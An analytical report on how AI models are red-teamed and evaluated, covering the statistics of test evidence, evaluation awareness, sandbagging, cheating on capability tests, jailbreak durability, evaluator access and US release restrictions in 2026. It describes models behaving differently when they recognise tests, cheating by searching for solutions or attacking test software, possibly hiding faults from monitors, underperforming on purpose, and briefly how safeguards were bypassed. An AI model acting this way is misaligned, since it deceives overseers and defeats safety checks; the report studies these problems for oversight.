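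This is a partial way around Kaur's boundary, which assumes that testers record only whether each attempt succeeded. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one particular sentence about a dangerous substance, because that takes little computation. Estimating the chance of any useful answer takes a great deal of repeated sampling. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, but a popular product receives far more than that. Jones and colleagues also assumed that users send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did, but an attacker who learns what works will send different ones.

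### One skilled campaign or thousands of prompts

Fixed prompts are inefficient for finding rare harm because even an unsafe model responds safely to nearly all of them. A skilled red team that adapts its attacks can do much better. Let d be the chance that the team's whole campaign succeeds if the model is dangerous (the detection rate), and f the chance that it succeeds if the model is acceptable (the false-alarm rate). The likelihood ratio of a clean campaign is then (1 − d)/(1 − f).

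In Kaur's example, d is 0.9 and f is 0.1, so one clean campaign cuts the odds of danger ninefold, about as much as 4,400 fixed prompts would at a harm rate of 0.1%. Three independent clean campaigns cut the odds more than 700-fold.

The advantage comes from the gap between d and f. A team that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones learns nothing when it fails. If d is 0.9 and f is 0.85, five clean campaigns together are weaker evidence than one from the first team. The gap can easily be this small when testers set a low bar for success, such as getting a model to discuss a forbidden subject at all.

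Kaur made these values up to show how the formula works, and real ones are difficult to measure. To estimate d, testers must try their methods on a model they know to be dangerous. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. Estimating f requires a model known to be acceptable, which is even harder to find.

A model's failure on a task is better evidence of limited capability when a reference model has succeeded at the same task. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardened network, the model could have been weak or the task could have been close to impossible. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra later succeeded, which ruled out the second explanation. If a new model fails on the same network, the institute will have much better reason to think it less capable than those two, provided that the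 new model was trying.

A hundred prompts from one expert, each based on the last answer, make up one campaign rather than a hundred independent trials. An independent repeat requires different people who don't know what the first tester tried. A regulator would therefore learn more by requiring several separate teams than by requiring a minimum number of prompts, although teams with the same training may miss the same problems.

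### What an attack success rate measures

Red teams often summarize their work as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. Chouldechova and colleagues show that this figure usually counts the goals testers achieved, so it depends on how many tries they allowed for each goal. They cite a study by Huang and colleagues that reported 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 chances to get a harmful answer to each request, while the older method had one. A prompt that works once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

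Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, undisguised, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open-weight model from Meta. They tried each request 50 times with the randomness turned up, and at least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best specialized jailbreak in an earlier comparison had scored 88%, though with a slightly different judge.

The judge that decides whether an answer is harmful, usually another AI model, can also distort the figure. In one worked example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But it makes different kinds of mistake on each, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Some of the requests also aren't harmful. The set of 160 requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully.

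A developer can make a model look safer than it is by allowing fewer tries, which lowers the measured rate of successful attacks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, but that figure doesn't show how often a persistent user would succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time, but if the model always answered the same few requests and refused the rest, repeating a refused request would gain nothing.

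### When one pass makes the next more likely

All the sample sizes above assume that the attempts are independent. Testers usually write many prompts from one template, so a model that refuses the first version will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts in a family and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones.

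Stronger correlation can make further testing useless. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) studied safety software of the kind that shuts down a nuclear reactor. They imagined an assessor who is fairly sure that test results are independent but allows a 5% chance that each pass makes the next one more likely. They calculated the lowest confidence in the software consistent with these beliefs. As clean results accumulate, this confidence rises, peaks, and then falls toward zero.

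Confidence falls because of the assessor's small doubt. If the software has any real chance of failing each independent test, a clean run becomes less likely the longer it gets. If something about the tests guarantees a pass, perhaps because they are all too easy or the scorer misses failures, a long clean run is expected. A longer run therefore makes the second explanation more plausible. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), found cases in which a clean run should inspire less confidence than a run with some failures. This may be partly because a failure proves that the tests can catch one.

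Salako and Zhao calculated a worst case, and most assessors would probably be more confident than that. But the worry fits AI unusually well, because some models can recognize a test, and a model that behaved well whenever it recognized one would always pass. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier work and noted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test itself had become more important.

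Testers may also be asking the wrong questions. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar set with 9,089 real requests from chatbot users and found little in common. This is only limited evidence against the test prompts, because they are meant to resemble attacks, and there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. The setting can matter more than the wording. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that broke no rules as plain chatbots but broke them in stress tests that gave them tools and the authority to act. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "evaluation deception" for treating a narrow test result as evidence of general safety.

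*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that red teaming cannot give a rigorous, measurable guarantee, and proposes basing safety claims on a mathematical model instead. Littlewood and Strigini had already objected in 1993 that a proof applies to a description of a system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. They saw no way to demonstrate extremely low failure rates for complex software. Society could use such systems with limited confidence, do without them, or openly accept a higher risk, which they regarded as a political decision.

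### When testing pays: a worked illustration

A test can prevent enough harm to justify its cost even if it proves little. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. A test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result can change the decision.

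The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to release a model, where holding it back corresponds to treatment. The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works. The unit of harm is one needless delay, which is the harm from holding back a safe model.

- p is the chance that the model is dangerous.
- d, the detection rate, is 0.5, so the test misses half of all dangerous models.
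- f, the false-alarm rate, is 0.1.
- k, the cost of the test, including the time it takes, is 0.2.
- L, the loss from releasing a dangerous model, is 100.

Releasing the model untested has an expected cost of pL. Testing it, and holding it back only if the test finds danger, costs k for the test, (1 − p)f for false alarms and p(1 − d)L for missed dangers. Testing is therefore cheaper when

pdL > (1 − p)f + k

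The left side is the expected loss the test prevents, and the right side is the test's expected cost. With these numbers, testing is worthwhile once p exceeds about 0.6%. Even a mediocre test can therefore be worthwhile when the developer thinks the model has less than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

But the developer can also hold the model back without testing it, which has an expected loss of 1 − p. This is the best choice when p exceeds about 1.4%. At a p of 5%, the expected loss is 5 units for releasing untested, 2.8 for testing and 0.95 for holding back. A test that misses half of all dangerous models is too weak to justify releasing a model that is seriously suspected of being dangerous. If d rises from 0.5 to 0.9, testing is the best choice over a much wider range of p, from about 0.3% to 6.4%. Halving k, the cost of the test, helps far less. With d still at 0.5, the range is then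 0.4% to 1.6%.

A law that required testing every model regardless of risk would therefore waste money on those below the lower threshold. A pass on a weak test also shouldn't be enough to release a model above the upper one. For models that OpenAI already rates Critical, testers should apply the calculation to the safeguards, with p as the chance that the safeguards fail. The illustration somewhat undervalues testing here because, in it, a developer who finds a danger can only delay. In practice, the developer can often repair the weakness and release the model soon afterwards.

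The rule also helps explain why developers may test too little. If a company expects to bear only a tenth of the loss from a dangerous release, it will act as if L were 10, and testing will seem worthwhile only when p exceeds about 5.9%. When p is between 0.6% and 5.9%, the company would release the model untested, even though society would be better off if the company tested it or held it back.

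The usual economic remedy is a tax equal to the harm that a company imposes on others. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue that such a tax would not produce the best outcome, because people disagree about the risks and a regulator cannot observe what developers expect. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether the model goes on sale. The 2025 version of their paper mentions red teaming as one way to reduce the uncertainty. Because some models could skip the trial, their proposal supports requiring tests for suspect models more than for all models.

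### The price of false reassurance

The calculation so far assumes that a missed danger does the same harm whether or not anyone tested the model. Critics of mandatory testing doubt this, because a pass may make customers, officials and the developer less careful. Suppose that a pass multiplies the loss from a missed danger by m. Testing then beats releasing untested when

pL[1 − m(1 − d)] > (1 − p)f + k

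With the numbers from the illustration, the thresholds move as follows:

| Detection rate | Loss from a missed danger after a pass | Testing beats untested release if p is above | Testing beats holding back if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | unchanged | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| 50% | up by half | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| 50% | doubled | never | 0.7% |
| 90% | unchanged | 0.3% | 6.4% |
| 90% | up by half | 0.4% | 4.4% |
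| 90% | doubled | 0.4% | 3.3% |

If a pass raises the loss by half, the weaker test doesn't beat untested release until p reaches about 1.2%, and by then holding the model back is better than either, so the weaker test is no longer the best choice at any level of risk. If a pass doubles the loss, the test is worse than no test at every level of risk, because the extra harm from the half it misses cancels the benefit of the half it catches.

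In general, testing can never be better than untested release once m reaches 1/(1 − d). That threshold is 2 for a test that catches half of all dangerous models and 10 for one that catches nine out of ten, so the objection is serious for weak tests but fairly minor for good ones. m is also harder to estimate than d or f, because it depends on how people react to the news of a pass. It could even be below 1 if the developer watches the model more closely after release because of the testers' report.

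Developers could reduce m by publishing what a test could detect along with its result. Kaur suggests that they report the number of independent attempts, the upper limit on the harm rate, and the red team's success rate against a model known to be dangerous, instead of stating that testers saw no harmful outputs. In nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one measure of harm for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both harmful results and attempts.

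## Experiments on whether the tests can be trusted

Since 2025, researchers have run experiments to measure how well models recognize a test and how much testers miss when they have too little time or money.

### Telling a test from real use

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and programming sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a record came from. Their main score is the chance that a model rates a random record from a test as more test-like than a random record from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

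Small differences between the scores mean little. Every model rated records written by Claude as more like real use than records written by other models, and the headline scores don't correct for this. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. But this assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

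*EvalDetectBench* used mostly well-known benchmarks, while *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes better-disguised tests. UK AISI ran ordinary programming tasks through its test software and asked models to tell the results apart from its own real use of Claude Code. The models did little better than guessing. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 could identify the institute's tests of whether a model would sabotage safety research. They probably recognized these tests by their subject, since the test software alone was not enough. Red teams may find this hard to fix, because a request to attack a network looks suspicious however realistic the network is.

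An agent can also investigate its surroundings. In April 2026, UK AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### What models do when they recognize a test

Models sometimes mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in up to a third of its runs. They also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the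 model mentioned tests so often.

A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognized it. Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight models using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In every model, a probe could distinguish test prompts from real ones fairly well. But when the researchers gave the models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that the model had recognized a test. The prompts where a model did mention a test weren't reliably the ones with the strongest internal signal. Part of the signal may reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and chats, so a probe could overstate what a model has understood.

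Researchers can also change the internal signal to see what effect it has. Heidari and colleagues strengthened it in four of the models, which then generally talked about tests more. Weakening it made little consistent difference, because the models rarely mentioned tests to begin with. Li and colleagues cite three other teams, including one at Anthropic, that changed how safely models behaved by strengthening or removing such signals. This suggests that recognizing a test can cause a model to behave differently.

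Anthropic now looks for this effect in its own audits. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, its investigators' tools indicated that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about how those choices changed. Readers therefore can't tell whether 43% is a serious problem, because the model may have become more honest when it suspected a test, or only more cautious in its wording.

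One small experiment suggests that the change can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2, the general-use version of Mythos 5.2, a task on which it cheated by taking a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work, used one task for the comparison and calls the result tentative. If the result holds up, a test this easy to recognize would record only about a fifth of the model's usual cheating.

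A model that behaves well in tests may have learned to hide its faults. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior fairly openly. This partly reassured METR, because OpenAI had caught and reported these faults and would presumably have caught worse ones. But METR warned that it might become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, since they could have learned to evade the monitors. By that reasoning, the better alignment scores that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra may show either that training worked or that the model hides its faults better.

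### Hiding an ability

Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. It would be especially dangerous in a capability test, because the developer might release the model with too few safeguards. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites experiments by van der Weij and colleagues in which leading models, when instructed, did badly on dangerous subjects but kept their general performance. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) confirms that even open-weight models several generations behind the leaders can do this subtly.

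It is less clear whether models sandbag without instructions. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had not caught a model doing so in any of its test runs. *Option-Order Randomisation* cites a 2024 experiment by Meinke and colleagues as evidence that some models do. In that experiment, the models came across a document warning that high arithmetic scores would lead developers to remove some of the models' abilities. Nobody told the models to underperform, but the researchers had given them a reason to. Real capability tests can provide a similar reason, because developers' published policies explain what happens when a model scores too well.

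Methods for detecting deliberate failure are unreliable. UK AISI found that probes worked well on small models, while monitors that read a model's outputs and reasoning got worse as the tasks got harder. Both were less accurate on a larger model doing a complex task with tools, perhaps because deliberate failure looks much like an honest mistake. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that the performance of probes also varies between models and that they generalize poorly from one type of deception to another.

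*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which a blue team tried to identify underperforming models while a red team tried to defeat its methods. UK AISI, which took part, tested ten detection methods this way. Checks based only on accuracy failed against models that imitated a weaker model well. Cruder attempts to underperform are easier to catch. *Option-Order Randomisation* reports that Llama-3-8B, when instructed to do badly, mostly chose answers by their position in the list. A more capable model could disguise this pattern.

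Further training can sometimes recover a hidden ability, but an outside tester needs permission to do this fine-tuning, which ordinary access through a developer's online service may not include.

### Cheating on tests

Some models make themselves look more capable than they are. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

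UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests, for example by searching for published solutions or attacking the test software. The Decoder reports rates of 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These are minimum figures because the institute's monitor may have missed some attempts. Asking the models was an unreliable check because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating.

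The institute reads the transcripts by hand before it publishes a score, and believes that no successful cheating has inflated its published results. This takes time, and sometimes the damage is too great to repair. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, its estimate of the task length the model could handle depended almost entirely on how it counted cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
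|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this on the long-term trend and scores from OpenAI. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' AI R&D abilities were also getting harder to measure.

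### How much a hurried test misses

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers usually cap the number a model may use on each task. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reported that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the institute raised this cap from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Older models gained less from the extra tokens.

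UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later study, measured the gap by how long tasks would take a human. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the leading models could complete two-hour hacking tasks, approximately, with 80% reliability. With 50 million, they could complete tasks of about 14 hours at the same reliability. A tester with the smaller budget would therefore underestimate the length of task the models could complete by a factor of about seven. No model had finished The Last Ones, the institute's small test network, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

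The budget also affects the apparent speed of progress. UK AISI's estimate that this task length doubles every 4.7 months came from tests with the smaller budget. With the larger budget, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper. If that ratio held for the whole period, the doubling time would be about three months.

Cost doesn't explain the low caps very well. In the March tests, an average run with 50 million tokens cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. At that average, running 78 tasks ten times each would cost about $7,800, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Newer models may cost more per run, and harder tasks need larger budgets, but a law could reasonably require a large developer to pay for this.

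Extra tokens help most on tasks where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an attack. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. A test that allows few tokens is therefore likely to understate hacking ability more than medical knowledge.

Better tools also raise test scores. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and software around one model, which raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved setup also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the original setup needed. On a public programming benchmark, the best outside software raised average success by almost 40% in late 2024, although the gap has since shrunk.

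Fine-tuning may undo protections that look sound in a test. In October 2026, UK AISI studied open-weight protein models whose developers had removed harmful material from the training data. It found this filtering effective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

### How long safeguards hold

By December 2025, UK AISI's experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. A requirement that experts find none would have blocked all of those systems, so the time an attack takes is a more useful measure.

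On this measure, some companies have improved greatly. The institute compared protections against biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first with a publicly known weakness, but more than seven hours to develop a new attack on the second. A novice would presumably need much longer. The comparison covers only one pair of models, in one of the best-defended fields.

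Other protections remain weak. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI, reports that experts might need 30 minutes to jailbreak one company's latest model and five hours to jailbreak another's. UK AISI usually found safeguards much easier to get past in subjects other than biology, and attacks on open-weight models were very fast. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. UK AISI thinks the effort a company puts into safeguards matters most, which supports testing each new system separately instead of assuming that more capable models are better protected.

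Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate the work. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The seven hours measured in 2025 may no longer show how long a well-equipped attacker would need.

### Weaknesses found before and after release

Red teams find problems that developers can fix before release, as Anthropic did with jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4. Yet people often find further weaknesses within days of a release. *State of Jailbreaks* explains that a model can look robust in its system card and still be jailbroken publicly because companies concentrate their defenses on a few kinds of request, such as those about biological weapons, while the public tries everything else. Getting a model to tell a toxic joke therefore doesn't show that its defenses against requests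 about biological weapons have failed.

Some later discoveries are more serious. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and peralice published the experiment on its cheating two days later. Anthropic had measured how often recognizing a test affected the model's choices, but peralice showed a large change in one kind of misconduct. Pre-release checks also missed Claude Mythos 5's recklessness, which was discovered through accidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the company raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" after such incidents.

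These cases show that testers need to keep working after a model is released, when they can use what the public has learned. The cases don't show what share of weaknesses pre-release tests catch, because developers may quietly fix many of the problems they find early, while later discoveries attract attention.

### Access for outside evaluators

METR published summaries of five checks between June and November 2026. It did the work through an API (a connection to the developer's computers) and also used information from the developer.

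| Model | Source | What METR used | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | METR, June | 38 of its hardest software tasks, one research task | No upper limit on the model's ability |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR, June | Software tasks, raw chain of thought, answers to a questionnaire | Cheating made the estimate unreliable |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR, September | 10 business days of API access, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview | Relied primarily on Anthropic's information and background trends |
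| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR, September | Five tasks in 10 business days of API access | Did not assess alignment |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR, November | API access to an early version, some company information | Observations dated from September 23 |

UK AISI spent about ten business days just improving the tools around one model, so a tester with only that long must choose between improving the setup and running the hardest tasks properly. The Mythos 5.2 observations also predate the release by nearly seven weeks, and the model may have changed in that time.

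The companies had some control over what METR published. Anthropic could review and edit the summaries of METR's three checks between September and November before METR approved the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. METR understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and says the review did not change its conclusions. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

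METR wants access to companies' internal systems as well as their models, because it cannot otherwise check whether a model has learned to evade monitoring. It has obtained some internal access. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR's list of updates also describes two exercises in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the monitors that companies use on their internal agents, first at Anthropic and then, with a Redwood Research employee, at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. A further assessment, of automated research at Anthropic, used much more internal information than the check of Mythos 5.2.

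Deeper access also creates a security risk, because an evaluator that holds unreleased models and company secrets is a more attractive target. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its computer systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

### Security theater

In 2024, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues asked in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether red teaming was a "silver bullet or security theater." Security theater is a visible precaution that makes people feel safer without doing much to protect them. They compared real exercises and research papers, and found little agreement on what red teaming was for, who should do it, what they should test or what should follow from the results. They thought red teaming was valuable, but argued that treating it as the answer to every risk came close to security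 theater.

Some tests have since changed what developers do, which is the best reply to the criticism that red teaming is a performance for the public. UK AISI works with companies to find and fix weaknesses in their safeguards, and attacks on the best of those safeguards went from taking minutes to taking hours. But the criticism still applies to a short test with no stated budget or standard for success, because such a test can satisfy a rule without revealing much. A legal duty to "red team" would have the same problem unless it specified the access, effort and reporting required.

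### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a different objection in their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. They argued that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context that the model doesn't have. A persuasive email may be marketing or part of a fraud, and the text alone may not show which. They therefore wanted to put most defenses against misuse outside the model, such as email filters that catch the fraud however the criminal wrote it.

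Anthropic's products support part of this argument. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while approved organizations can apply for the less restricted Mythos. A single verdict on the model would be wrong for at least one of the two products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without the safeguards Anthropic adds in production, the model refused malicious requests in agent tests less often than any other model the company evaluated. That result describes one layer of protection and can't show how the complete product performs.

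The objection is weaker when applied to dangerous capabilities. GPT-6 Astra could take over UK AISI's hardened network because of what the model can do, and no email filter would change that. Once testers specify the tools and the budget, ability is largely a property of the model alone, even though safety may not be. Narayanan and Kapoor also supported red teaming by outside testers as an early warning, so that the rest of society could prepare its defenses. Their argument is a stronger objection to a law that treats a pass as proof of safety than to a law that requires a test.

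### Does a pass make people careless?

None of the experiments above measured whether people drop other protections after a model passes a test, and none documented a case of a developer or customer doing so.

Anthropic's recent decisions have mostly been cautious. In September 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 5.5 fell short of its higher threshold for biological weapons, but kept the expanded safeguards it had used for Claude Fable 5. It had also found no critical jailbreak in the model's cyber protections, but temporarily widened their safety margin, which meant blocking some harmless requests.

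Claude Fable 5.1 is the closest to a counterexample. Anthropic began letting all its users search source code for vulnerabilities, and adjusted the safeguards to block fewer requests by mistake. But it widened the safety margin for that model too, and in its summary it doesn't attribute the looser rule to a passed test. This is limited evidence from one company, which chose what to publish. The evidence also doesn't cover customers and officials, who may know only that a model passed.

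## Releases held back in the United States in 2026

No federal statute made testing a condition of release in 2026, but developers and officials still held back several of the strongest models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public in June, and three days later the US government forced the company to restrict it, although red teams had attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. These cases give some idea of how a release gate works in practice and what its drawbacks are.

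### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had reached five million times without detecting it.

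Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The company expected other developers, some perhaps less careful, to have similar models before long, and wanted defenders to fix as many security flaws as they could before then. 9to5Mac reports that a later expansion was to bring the program to around 200 organizations in more than 15 countries.

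Anthropic released Fable 5, the first model of this class available to the public, on June 9, 63 days after the announcement. The company spent part of that time on safeguards, and in the last month it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

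Anthropic probably had the strongest hacking model in existence, Mythos Preview, and chose not to sell it to most of its customers. This is the best evidence against the premise that developers will be too careless if left alone. But Anthropic could not keep the ability off the market by itself. OpenAI soon launched GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on one of the British institute's test networks. A company that waits while its rival sells loses business and gives the public only a little extra time, so the episode also supports a rule that applies equally to all developers.

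### CAISI's agreements with five developers

On May 5, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would give it access to unreleased models for testing. It had had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated these to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) counts every major American developer as taking part, but Meta is not among these five companies.

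By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers sometimes supplied versions with reduced safeguards, which capability tests need. CAISI has also tested the safeguards. In earlier work with Anthropic, it found that users could bypass them by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request or by substituting characters. Anthropic fixed both weaknesses.

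The agreements are voluntary. CAISI has no permanent legal standing, so a later administration could close it or change its purpose without asking Congress. It has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the post after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. SecureWorld proposes judging CAISI by whether its assessments change what companies release and how, rather than by how many models it has tested. The first public case of such a change came within two months.

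### The June order

President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on AI on May 21. He rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after the investor David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. Trump himself worried that the order could weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday (2026). He signed a lighter version on June 2. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that it cut the government review period from 90 days to 30.

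The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmark includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model," and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get the model early.

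The order expressly does not authorize any mandatory license, permit or approval before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that the review window lasts at most 30 days, that developers need not wait for it to end, and that the government cannot veto a release.

Under the text, the 30 days of government access come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners," although many reports described them as a review before public release. If a developer used the full period, companies that defend banks and power grids would also have to wait 30 days. The public could easily wait longer, because the partner stage would come first.

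The benchmark is also limited to cyberattacks. The order sets no threshold for biological weapons, where it is hardest to tell whether a model is dangerous, and doesn't address loss of control.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory approval, his Commerce Department took a released model off the market by sending Anthropic a directive under export control powers. The United States normally uses these powers to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the directive.

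The directive barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived and including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not specify the security concern.

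The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with a prompting method that got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated this with weaker models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model the company tried could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

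A jailbreak matters less if it gives attackers only what they can already get elsewhere. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion, but the conclusion had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief now at the AI security company Corridor, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw "any factual basis for this action," according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this account is right, the department had shut down a model even though its own testers thought highly of the safeguards.

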